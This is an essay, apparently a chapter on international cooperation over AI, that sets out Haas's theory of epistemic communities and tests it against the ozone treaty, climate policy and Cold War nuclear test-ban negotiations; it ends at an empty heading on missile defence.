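# Epistemic communities and scientific networks in international cooperation on AI

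## What is an epistemic community, and how can experts change what states want?

An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Political scientists use the idea to explain why governments sometimes agree on matters that few politicians understand, such as banking rules, whale stocks or the chemistry of the upper atmosphere. The sociologist Burkart Holzner used the term in 1968, and scholars of international relations took it up in the 1970s. Its present meaning comes from a special issue of the journal *International Organization* that the political scientist Peter Haas edited in 1992.

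The idea of an epistemic community matters for artificial intelligence because governments must decide whether to restrain a technology whose dangers they cannot assess without help. Researchers worried about catastrophe, lawyers worried about discrimination, analysts worried about rival powers, and scientists employed by companies all offer to assess those dangers. Whether any of these groups could bring competing states to cooperate depends on how experts influence governments, and most research on that question concerns other problems.

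Theorists of international cooperation usually take state interests such as security or wealth as given, and ask whether power, institutions or bargaining will let governments achieve them. Haas (1992) objected that leaders who face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their interests are. For example, a minister cannot tell whether the country would gain from banning a refrigerant without knowing what the gas does high in the atmosphere. Better intelligence about other governments' intentions would not help much, and he could not make sense of raw measurements. He needs someone to interpret the physical or social process at work and say what is likely to follow from each course of action.

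### Four criteria and a test

Haas set four criteria for the groups that supply such interpretations, and cholera illustrates each of them. Scientists long disagreed about whether a microbe or foul vapours caused the disease, and governments adopted international sanitary rules only after that dispute ended in the late 1890s, as Cross recounts in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013).

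Members of an epistemic community share principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act. Doctors fighting cholera, for example, might believe that saving lives justifies some delay to shipping. Members also share causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which policies would change it. The doctors believe that a microbe spreads cholera through dirty water, so they favor building sewers over perfuming the air. Members accept the same tests of validity, which are standards for deciding whether a claim is sound. By the doctors' standards, finding the microbe in patient after patient is better evidence of the cause than a bad smell near the victims, which they don't count as evidence at all. Finally, members pursue a common policy enterprise, a shared aim and set of practices to which they apply their knowledge, such as writing inspection rules for ports.

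Members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists. Haas requires only that they have a strong claim to a body of knowledge that society values. They also need not be right. Haas uses "consensual knowledge" to mean findings that the relevant experts accept, and he studies its political influence rather than its truth. Shared understanding among well-meaning people can even lead to bad outcomes. Haas points to research on the "cult of the offensive", the belief in the advantages of attacking first that took hold in Europe before the First World War.

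He then uses the criteria to distinguish epistemic communities from other groups involved in a policy. In a figure, he sorts the groups by whether they share causal and principled beliefs, agree on a knowledge base, and have common interests.

| Group | Shared causal beliefs | Shared principled beliefs | Consensual knowledge | Common interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
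| Interest groups and social movements | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disciplines and professions | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bureaucratic coalitions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Legislators and government agencies | No | No | No | No |

Economists share methods and findings but not goals, so they form a profession rather than an epistemic community. A subgroup such as the Keynesians, who favour government spending to fight unemployment, may form an epistemic community within that profession. Government agencies are different from both, because their officials work largely to protect their missions and budgets. An expert who takes a government post still belongs to an epistemic community if its shared beliefs continue to guide their advice.

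Haas claims that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would continue because it would still have the same things to gain. This difference offers a way to tell the two apart. His example is whaling, where cetologists (scientists who study whales), whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners all took part in the debate. By his reasoning, a whale count that nobody could explain should lead the cetologists to withdraw for a while, but the managers and campaigners could continue.

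Haas derives this demanding standard more from his definition than from observation. His own article gives a reason to doubt that communities meet it, since he writes that members' ties to one another strengthen their commitment and inhibit them from recanting. He does have examples of people who put evidence ahead of preference. C. Everett Koop, the United States Surgeon General, opposed abortion personally but resisted pressure to oppose it on medical grounds, and a Catholic priest trained in carbon dating gave evidence against the claim that the Turin shroud was Christ's. But these are individuals, and it is harder to change the position of a network with a policy to promote. *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop's (2011) survey of the literature, also cites research on nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union whose policy preferences varied with their country and their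 position between left and right. Haas never supposed that experts lack values, but if politics affects how they read the evidence, a community may be slow to notice the anomaly that should make it withdraw.

### From advice to policy

Haas describes how expert opinion changes state behaviour in terms of uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. Leaders are at first reluctant to seek advice, and ministries follow habit, so it often takes a crisis before they listen to outside experts. Sometimes the experts cause the shock themselves, when newspapers report a finding that alarms both voters and ministers. In such moments, ordinary political calculations and routines become less reliable. Leaders who do not understand the situation cannot work out which allies or strategies will keep them in power, and standing procedures fail because they were not designed for the problem.

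The experts then interpret the problem by explaining what causes what, who would win and lose under each policy, and how the problem connects with others. They may tell a government directly what its interests are, or describe the problem so that ministers reach the conclusion themselves. Much of their power comes from ruling out options. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." A policy that the experts have declared unworkable may never reach the minister's desk.

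The effect of a single briefing fades, so lasting influence requires posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and the secretariats of international organisations, where experts draft the papers that others negotiate over. Their ideas then reach other states in two ways. Colleagues abroad, who know each other from conferences, journals and joint research, press the same view on their own governments. Or one government adopts the view and its officials persuade their counterparts, so even a purely national community can influence other states.

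An agency that operates on experts' assumptions tends to keep doing so after the experts leave, and institutions can help cooperation outlast the power of the states that first imposed it. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, treat this process as a kind of evolution, in which experts produce new policies, spread them, and help governments select some of them. They caution that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support the practices that experts recommend.

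William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis, as summarised by Cross, describe how governments changed their minds about trade in services. At first, governments did not speak of services as trade at all, and they thought it risky to open those markets. A mixed group of lawyers, officials, academics, journalists and industry specialists persuaded them that liberalisation would benefit everyone, and services entered the negotiations on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty. The group's influence waned once governments had accepted the idea.

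But learning does not always favour cooperation. Haas mentions international commodity agreements, where the attempt at coordination collapsed after new research convinced governments that joint action would bring no joint gain.

### How a changed estimate reverses a preference

A small calculation makes the central claim precise. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real case. Two states are considering restraint in some hazardous activity, and restraint would cost each of them 10. Without it, an accident occurs with probability *p* and costs each of them 200. With restraint on both sides, no accident occurs. A state that compares expected costs prefers mutual restraint when

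200 × *p* > 10, that is, when *p* > 0.05.

Suppose that ministers in both capitals believe *p* to be 0.02. The expected loss is then 4, restraint would leave each state 6 worse off, and both refuse restraint. Scientists they trust then agree that the true figure is 0.10. The expected loss rises to 20, and restraint now leaves each state 10 better off. Each state has the same power as before and still wants to minimize its own losses, but it now prefers restraint because a causal belief has changed.

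The same arithmetic shows when advice makes no difference. Neither state changes its policy if the estimate moves from 0.02 to 0.04, or from 0.10 to 0.30. If half the scientists estimate 0.02 and half estimate 0.10, a minister can cite a respectable estimate for either policy. And if restraint means giving up 25 instead of 10, the threshold rises to 0.125, so neither state will choose restraint even if every scientist estimates 0.10.

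Real advice is rarely as simple as in this example. Haas, drawing on the social theorist Jon Elster, argues that decision makers can at most list what might happen, without assigning probabilities. An expert may therefore influence them more by adding a possibility to the list than by refining a probability. The example also compares only mutual restraint with no restraint. If one state's caution protects the other, each has a reason to leave the restraint to the other, and agreeing about *p* will not remove that reason.

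### When experts prevail

After 1992 other scholars tried to establish when experts succeed. Cross collects their findings, many of them from single case studies. Together with Haas's argument they suggest five conditions:

- Leaders are uncertain, because the problem is new or complex or because past policy has disappointed them. Experts do best early, while the terms of the debate are still open.
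- The experts agree among themselves, and more closely than their competitors do. Good quantitative data help here. Some researchers add that natural systems make easier subjects than social ones.
- They have access to the people who decide, and to all of them if several must consent.
- A feasible remedy exists. Alternative energy, to take Cross's example, became a serious option once conventional energy grew expensive.
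- The remedy is compatible with powerful interests and with the norms of the institutions that would have to carry it out.

Cross doubts that uncertainty matters as much as others claim. She argues that world politics is nearly always uncertain, so uncertainty cannot explain why some experts prevail and others do not. A crisis makes leaders more likely to ask for advice but no more likely to follow it, and a group may need to earn its reputation before the crisis to be heard during it.

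Cross focuses on internal cohesion and asks how strong an epistemic community is, rather than whether one exists, as earlier writers did. She proposes to measure strength by the members' selection and training, the frequency and quality of their meetings, their professional norms and their common culture. This lets her include many people who are not scientists, a possibility that Haas had allowed but most of his successors had ignored. Diplomats, generals, judges and bankers may qualify. Clergy may too, based on Nukhet Sandal's study of Protestant leaders who helped to end apartheid in South Africa. Campaigners for a free Tibet do not qualify, because they are motivated by moral conviction rather than professional expertise.

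Cross's best evidence comes from the European Union. Generals and admirals on its Military Committee told her in 2009 that they reached common advice easily. Senior officers whose governments order them to oppose a consensus often skip the meeting and send a deputy to read out the instructions. This detail is revealing, but members interviewed about their own group are likely to overstate how well they get along. Cross presents the link between cohesion and influence as a hypothesis for comparative research to test.

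Cross's account is in some tension with Haas's. Haas relied on tests of validity to produce agreement, while Cross thinks that strong social ties can get a group past its substantive disagreements and make it more persuasive to outsiders. Both surely happen, but a minister has more reason to trust experts who agree because of the evidence than experts who agree because they trained together and like each other, and the two groups look much alike to the minister. Full agreement may not be necessary. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American arms control community was a collection of factions with common rivals.

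### Objections

Leaders may simply choose the experts who suit them. Haas concedes that politicians do seek advice to justify what they have already decided, or to have someone to blame later. But he argues that a leader who does not know which policy would serve him cannot pick advisers for their conclusions, and that experts whom a government summons as cover may end up steering it. Dunlop finds evidence for both sides in the dispute over growth hormones for livestock. European and American authorities each used their own experts to defend their policies, and the two groups of experts read the same scientific evidence differently. Yet European Commission officials, who at first treated their experts as a convenience, came to learn more deeply from them over a long association. Haas's reply seems to hold where a government's aims are still unformed or where the relationship lasts for years,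 but it is weak where ministers arrive with a policy to defend.

Influence is also hard to separate from power. If a dominant state wanted an agreement anyway, the experts who drafted it deserve little credit. In *A World Economy Restored*, Ikenberry (1992) considers this possibility for the monetary agreement that the United States and Britain reached at Bretton Woods in 1944. He grants that American dominance is probably enough to explain why the postwar economy was open, but argues that it does not explain which kind of open economy emerged. The State Department wanted free trade, while the British cabinet wanted to protect full employment, even if that meant keeping the empire's preferential tariffs. The trade talks deadlocked. Treasury officials on both sides, drawing on the ideas of John Maynard Keynes, then shifted the negotiations to money, a less contentious subject on which governments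 could combine open trade with a commitment to jobs at home.

Still, Ikenberry calls these experts "at best, a primitive epistemic community". Policymakers such as Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury Secretary, had brought them into government, and the group took shape only during the negotiations. Its members shared a professional outlook but no body of causal science. Their ideas won because they suited the political needs of the moment and let politicians on both sides build new coalitions. Haas accepts that the case limits his theory and that experts can agree only in areas away from day-to-day politics.

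Ikenberry also says that even his modest claim would fail if leaders already had well-developed plans and called in like-minded specialists to refine them, or if they would have reached much the same settlement alone. Haas recommends testing every case in a similar way, by comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, looking at policy before and after, and asking what would otherwise have happened. This is a fair answer in principle, but Dunlop observes that scholars seldom use the counterfactual part.

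James Sebenius (1992), a specialist in negotiation, doubted that anyone could treat knowledge and power as separate causes. In *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, he complained that Haas and his colleagues had practically no theory of bargaining, although experts affect international outcomes only through bargaining. He described an epistemic community as a natural coalition of "believers" that tries to grow into a winning coalition by changing the zone of possible agreement as the parties perceive it. This zone is the set of deals that each party would prefer to no deal.

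To extend the earlier illustration, suppose restraint still costs one state 10 but costs the other 26. At *p* = 0.02 both lose from restraint, by 6 and by 22, and no payment between them could make the deal worthwhile for both. At *p* = 0.10 the first state gains 10 and the second loses 6. Any payment from the first to the second of more than 6 and less than 10 now leaves both better off, so the experts' estimate has created a zone of agreement. But the estimate does not determine whether the payment should be 6.50 or 9.50. That depends on which state could more easily do without a deal. Sebenius still sees a role for experts. He admits that negotiation analysis has the opposite gap, since it does not explain where preferences come from, and he credits Haas's approach with helping to fill it.

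Scholars have mostly studied cases in which experts got their way, a weakness that refining the theory cannot fix. Dunlop calls Haas's own cases extreme examples that show the most influence experts can have. Cross notes that even Anthony Zito, a sceptic, deliberately chose an easy test, European policy on acid rain. Dunlop found 638 works that had cited Haas's article by 2011, but few of them identified a community by his four criteria. Most used the phrase loosely for any experts who give advice.

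Her answer is that researchers should ask whether policymakers learned from experts, not whether a treaty followed, because experts are rarely present when governments make decisions. This lower standard is fairer to the experts, but it also makes the theory easier to satisfy and sets aside the international coordination that Haas wanted to explain. Cross suggests applying her measures of cohesion to failed cases as well. Both scholars cite one study that moves in this direction, Jeremy Youde's work on AIDS policy in South Africa, where an epistemic community met a "counter-epistemic community" that explained the disease differently and proposed radically different remedies. A government in that position can find experts to support whichever policy it prefers.

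## Did scientists bring about the ozone agreement, and why not a similar one on climate?

The treaty that protects the ozone layer is the standard example of scientists bringing governments together. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that destroy ozone, and almost every state later joined the treaty. How much credit the scientists deserve depends partly on what they knew when governments acted.

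### From hypothesis to phase-out

CFCs are not flammable, corrosive or toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air, but he thought they were harmless. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, disagreed in a June 1974 paper. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997), Molina and Rowland theorized that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

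American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the stratosphere and endanger people, a standard that did not require proof. The agency banned CFCs from most spray cans the next year. The European Community rejected such bans and settled for voluntary codes.

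The scientific case then weakened. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted an ozone loss of 16 percent, but its 1982 and 1983 reports suggested 2 to 4 percent. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols had they known this in 1977. *Ozone Diplomacy, Ozone Regime Negotiations, and the Arctic* (Özçelik, 2021) begins the history of ozone diplomacy with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed governments to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs.

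In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Satellites had missed the drop because programmers had set the computers to reject such low readings as errors.

This "ozone hole" alarmed the public, but scientists had not attributed it to CFCs when governments signed the treaty. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, testified that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the negotiations, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically significant loss over the middle latitudes, and the few ground-level readings of ultraviolet light had fallen. Benedick was the chief American negotiator and had some interest in making his treaty look far-sighted. But Maxwell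 and Briscoe, who give industry much more of the credit, also found that the cause of the hole was still in dispute.

The experts did agree on a forecast. An international group of about 150 scientists had worked for more than a year on an assessment for NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies. In 1986 they concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause large losses of ozone. On 16 September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve CFCs by 1998 and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals that contain bromine.

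Proof that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer came soon after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. About two weeks after the signing, an Antarctic expedition announced high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet seen. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that CFCs and halons were responsible for the Antarctic ozone hole and that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. This report appeared six months after the signing, so it could not have prepared the way for Montreal, although Sunstein lists it among the assessments that did. It does help to explain why governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000. Later revisions extended the controls from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

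### The experts and their posts

Peter Haas made the ozone case a model for his theory of epistemic communities. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas 1992) draws on more than 35 interviews and on files from the State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme. He credits a community of "atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers" with affecting the timing and strictness of the controls. Its members persuaded individuals and, in some places, took over decision-making channels. Most important, in his view, they influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, which changed the conditions under which every other government and company had to decide.

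UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the members Haas identified, and many of them held powerful posts. Mostafa Tolba, a microbiologist, ran the UN Environment Programme. Lee Thomas headed the EPA, and Benedick and his superior John Negroponte handled the issue at the State Department. Robert Watson, an atmospheric physicist, worked at NASA. The two members based in Europe, Farman and the meteorologist Paul Crutzen, worked at research institutes and held no post in a ministry.

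European policy was correspondingly closer to what the manufacturers wanted. Company executives often sat on official delegations, and Benedick recalls finding a European Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. In 1985 the British government stopped paying for the Antarctic research that had discovered the ozone hole. The Community wanted to freeze CFCs when the United States was proposing to cut them by 95 percent. Haas notes that once Britain had rotated off the small committee that drafted the Community's position, that committee could support stricter controls, although Britain could still block them in the full committee.

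This contrast fits Haas's theory, but it doesn't show whether scientists' access to officials or economic interests explain the difference. Britain earned foreign exchange by exporting CFCs, so it had a reason to resist controls whoever advised its ministers. The membership list also makes the theory partly circular, because a community that included the head of the EPA and the chief negotiator would be expected to influence American policy. The claim that the community influenced policy is informative only if the research changed what these officials wanted.

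The better evidence for Haas's argument comes from inside DuPont, which had strong reason to doubt that CFCs deplete ozone. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, used models similar to those in the international assessment to test different rates of CFC production. Almost every scenario in which production grew led to significant ozone loss. Steed and McFarland advised holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

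### One body of science, several policies

Karen Litfin's 1994 book *Ozone Discourses* argues that knowledge and power shape each other, and that framing and interpretation matter more than Haas allows, according to *Science backs the politically correct*, a review on India Environment Portal. Much of this framing and interpretation falls to "knowledge brokers", who translate research for policymakers. These brokers may be officials who have never done an experiment, but in translating the research they choose what to emphasise.

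The argument over how far to cut CFCs supports Litfin. DuPont's scientists saw no imminent hazard at current emission levels, so the company favoured a freeze. EPA officials wanted to stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere, which they said would take an immediate cut of 85 percent. The two sides could accept the same chemistry and still disagree because they framed the problem differently. The final figure of 50 percent was a compromise between the American and European proposals, though Sunstein adds that some scientific evidence suggested little ozone would be lost with a cut of that size.

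American negotiators also stressed that some CFCs last for a century or more, which made waiting look reckless. Maxwell and Briscoe observe that the image of a hole attracted attention that a "decreasing trend" could not have. But framing did not help opponents of controls within the Reagan administration, whose suggestion that people could wear hats and sunglasses drew mostly ridicule.

Litfin's argument seems stronger for 1987 than for 1990. Before the signing, the evidence was compatible with a freeze, a halving or a near-ban. The Trends Panel's findings were compatible with a much narrower range of policies, and within a week of hearing them DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

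### DuPont and the price of substitutes

DuPont also had commercial reasons to accept controls. The American aerosol ban had left producers with too much capacity, and by the 1980s the two main CFCs made little money. DuPont had identified possible replacements in the late 1970s, but it expected them to cost 5 to 10 times as much. Customers would not pay that while CFCs were on sale. When regulation began to look less likely in the early 1980s, the company stopped funding the research.

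International limits on CFCs would create the market that replacements lacked. The replacements were difficult to make, so a few large companies could expect to dominate that market. A purely American law would have left European rivals free to go on selling CFCs. In 1988 the head of DuPont's Freon division spoke of "a billion-pound market", Dialogue Earth reports. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) emphasises this technological power of corporations and criticises the usual view that governments set rules and companies then adapt to them.

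Still, DuPont did not get the treaty it wanted. It preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, and it continued to argue that the science justified a limit but no immediate reduction. Congress later taxed its windfall profits and restricted some of the replacements. The commercial opportunity also depended on the scientists. By 1986 Steed believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted, and that threat would not have existed without the warnings about ozone. Litfin called the relation between regulation and substitutes a "chicken-and-egg situation". Maxwell and Briscoe, although they emphasize profit, conclude that scientific knowledge, political values and economic incentives were each necessary.

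### What the treaty was worth to the United States

Sunstein argues that the United States led because it had so much to gain. He reproduces EPA estimates from the period, with money in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
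| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The benefits are so large mainly because the EPA expected more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if nobody restricted CFCs. The conclusion hardly depends on this figure, which is open to question. Suppose an official gave the whole theory only a 2 percent chance of being right and expected no benefit if it was wrong. Acting alone would still have an expected benefit of about 27 billion dollars, against a cost of 21 billion. In the terms of the earlier illustration, the threshold for action was so low that experts did not need to settle the science to persuade a government to act.

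The last row shows why Washington wanted a treaty anyway. Other countries' emissions would grow, so by 2100 American cuts alone would have saved almost nothing. But poorer states had less to gain. An Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." No scientific report would have brought these countries in on its own. The Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and restricted trade with states that stayed outside, and the parties later created a fund to help them pay for the transition.

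Historians disagree about how much cost-benefit calculations mattered. DeCanio finds in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003) that economic arguments played a significant role. Benedick called a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers "a major break" in the dispute between the EPA and the White House budget office. Grundmann replies in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012) that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive, and that a coalition of scientists and officials prevailed despite long resistance from the White House.

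The dates support a modest version of Sunstein's claim. The State Department had set out its principles for a protocol in November 1986, and the council's study helped to settle a dispute that peaked the following year. So the study probably saved the American position but did not create it. This account is also broadly compatible with Haas's explanation, because all the estimated benefits depend on what Molina and Rowland had proposed. Experts changed the government's estimate of its own interests, as Haas says they do, and did not have to persuade it to make a sacrifice.

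### Why climate change went differently

Climate scientists copied much of the ozone model. In the summer of 1987 Benedick recommended that a formal international body, rather than a small group of largely self-selected scientists, assess climate research. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change the next year. By 2021 the panel was calling human influence on the warming climate unequivocal, a firmer conclusion than anyone could have drawn about the ozone hole in September 1987.

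Governments' commitments on climate did not keep pace with the science. The Framework Convention of 1992 set no numerical limits on emissions, largely because the United States opposed them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did set limits, but none for China or India, and the United States refused to ratify it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

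General attitudes to science cannot explain the difference, because the United States pressed a cautious Europe to act on ozone but was itself reluctant when Europe pressed it to act on climate. Sunstein points to prominent analyses in which Kyoto would have cost the United States more than it gained, even if every party had complied. He says these analyses were influential but does not vouch for their figures. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a reply to his paper, objects that national totals do not always drive policy and that it also matters who pays. CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so the cost of replacing them was spread thinly among buyers. Serious cuts in greenhouse gases, by contrast, threaten whole industries, while the benefits are spread across the world.

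A measurable cause explains the ozone agreement less well than the other features that set ozone apart from climate. CFCs have no natural source, which made it easier to trace the damage to them, but scientists can also measure carbon dioxide in the air very well, and agreement about its effects did not produce strong limits. The small number of CFC producers made a bargain easier once the producers wanted one, but before that it had helped a few European companies obstruct controls for a decade.

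Affordable substitutes probably did the most to bring about the ozone agreement. They turned the largest producer from an opponent into a supporter, and they let governments tighten the treaty as the evidence grew stronger. Imperial Chemical Industries, which had shaped Britain's opposition, also came to see a market for replacements, and by 1990 the European Community was asking for a complete phase-out. The Trends Panel had reported by then, so the change was not purely commercial. But climate scientists have produced many similar reports without a comparable effect. Experts could persuade governments to act on ozone before the proof was complete because the remedy was cheap. The remedy for climate change is expensive, and even a much stronger scientific consensus has not made up for that.

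A later dispute under the ozone treaty supports the same conclusion. Methyl bromide is a toxic fumigant that also destroys ozone, and American strawberry growers relied on it. The United States had led the campaign against CFCs, but in 2003 it warned that its leadership of the treaty could suffer if the other parties did not let it have its way on methyl bromide, according to E-IR, an international relations website.

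## How did scientists influence arms control during the Cold War?

Scientists had a part in the nuclear test ban of 1963, the limits on missile defence of 1972, and the American monitoring stations that opened near a Soviet test site in 1986. Arms control was harder for experts to influence than protection of the ozone layer. Refrigerant gases threatened every country in much the same way, but in a nuclear arms race each government sees the other as the threat. An adviser who wrongly assures ministers that the rival cannot cheat may leave their own country exposed.

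### The Conference of Experts

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Physicians and biologists warned that atmospheric tests would cause genetic damage worldwide, and by 1957 both superpowers were willing to discuss a ban. The United States would not sign one without a way to detect violations, and the Soviet Union suspected that inspectors would be spies. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides first work out whether they could detect secret tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but he agreed in May 1958.

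*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that the Americans wanted to use the meeting to find out whether a treaty was feasible, while the Soviets assumed that a treaty would follow and regarded the technical talks as a formality. The Soviets sent a senior diplomat with their scientists, and the State Department sent three junior observers.

The scientists met in Geneva for seven weeks. They readily agreed that sound, radio waves or radioactive debris would reveal explosions in the air or the sea. Only seismic waves can reveal a deep underground explosion, but thousands of earthquakes a year produce waves of similar size. The experts accepted one way of distinguishing them. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so its first wave lifts the ground at every distant station, while an earthquake's first wave lifts it at some stations and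 lowers it at others. Analysts need clear readings from several stations to apply this rule, so a denser network can identify smaller explosions.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 percent of events as small as one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT. Both sides accepted a compromise from William Penney, who led the British delegation, of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the remaining events, which the Soviets put at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The Western scientists wanted every unexplained event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted each government to have a veto. The experts left that question open.

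The choice of a five-kiloton threshold depended on how much undetected testing each side would tolerate, because nothing in seismology made that number the right one. Richards and Zavales regard how much to tolerate as a political question that governments repeatedly put to technical advisers. The agreement also relied on data from a single underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of 1957.

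### How new data undid the agreement

In October 1958 the United States gathered more data from Hardtack II, a series of tests in Nevada. In January 1959 American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that Penney's network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons. The British prime minister told Parliament that the new information "throws doubt on the effectiveness of the proposed control system", according to Hansard (1959). Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data, but in November they sent their seismologists to discuss it.

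Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, used the verbatim records to reconstruct these talks. Much of the dispute was about how large a seismic signal an explosion produces. The two delegations fitted different lines to data from the same tests, where *M* is seismic magnitude and *Y* is the explosive yield in kilotons:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

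For a 20-kiloton explosion, the formulas give similar magnitudes, 4.95 and 5.07. For one kiloton, they give 3.65 and 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so this gap makes a large difference to the number of earthquakes that would be larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year, while the Soviets' final estimate was 3,000.

Yurii Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, excluded readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where the structure of the Earth weakens seismic waves. Carl Romney, a seismologist at the US Defense Department, insisted on using every reading. Barth found that each scientist's position "correlated fully with his nationality", although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was desirable. He found no evidence that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had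 orders to disagree. In Haas's terms, the scientists belonged to the same discipline but did not share tests of validity, because they could not agree on which measurements to include.

They also argued over a theory that a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. Physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had developed the theory at the suggestion of Edward Teller, a leading weapons physicist who opposed a ban. Albert Latter, who also opposed a ban, presented it with Hans Bethe, who supported one. Bethe was willing to defend a finding that hurt his own cause, which is how Haas expects members of an epistemic community to behave. The head of the Soviet delegation asked whether Latter had come to help end weapons tests or to prevent that.

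Measurements seismologists published decades later suggest the Americans had been too pessimistic. The comparison is rough because the scales were in dispute.

| Source of estimate | Magnitude at 1 kiloton | Magnitude at 20 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| American delegation, 1959 | 3.65 | 4.95 |
| Soviet delegation, 1959 | 4.20 | 5.07 |
| Nevada test site, 1981 | 3.92 | 4.97 |
| Main Soviet test site, 1992 | 4.45 | 5.43 |

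Romney had also told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s it was clear the true number was about zero. The American government had meanwhile increased its funding of seismology more than thirtyfold, largely because of this dispute. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built Penney's network.

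### Inspections and the partial ban

In 1961 the United States wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory to verify a nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. The following year, at one of the Pugwash Conferences, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested that sealed automatic recorders, or "black boxes", might replace some of these inspections. The conferences were private meetings that had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957, and organisers of some present-day AI dialogues have taken them as a model.

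The Soviet government took up the suggestion after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. President Kennedy reduced his demand to between 8 and 10 inspections, but Khrushchev would accept only 2 or 3. The Americans thought seven black boxes might be enough, but the Soviets would accept only three. In July 1963 American negotiators tried once more for a comprehensive ban. They hoped Frank Press, the only seismologist in their delegation, could meet his Soviet counterparts, but the Soviets said they were all away from Moscow or otherwise unavailable.

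The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then agreed within days on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but has no provisions for inspection. The experts of 1958 had found tests easy to detect in all of these environments except space. The scientists had made this narrower agreement possible by separating the tests that governments could monitor from those they could not.

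Richards and Zavales argue that doubts about seismology did much to prevent a comprehensive treaty, and that more than 1,500 underground tests followed over three decades. But better seismology might not have been enough. Congress probably would not have approved a comprehensive ban even if the Soviets had accepted enough inspections, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the partial treaty only on condition that underground testing continued. The new data may also have given some officials a convenient reason to hold out. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that officials who met to discuss Hardtack also considered how a breakdown would look. One view was that failure over controls would leave the country in a "far better public relations position" than failure over wider disarmament.

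### Missile defence

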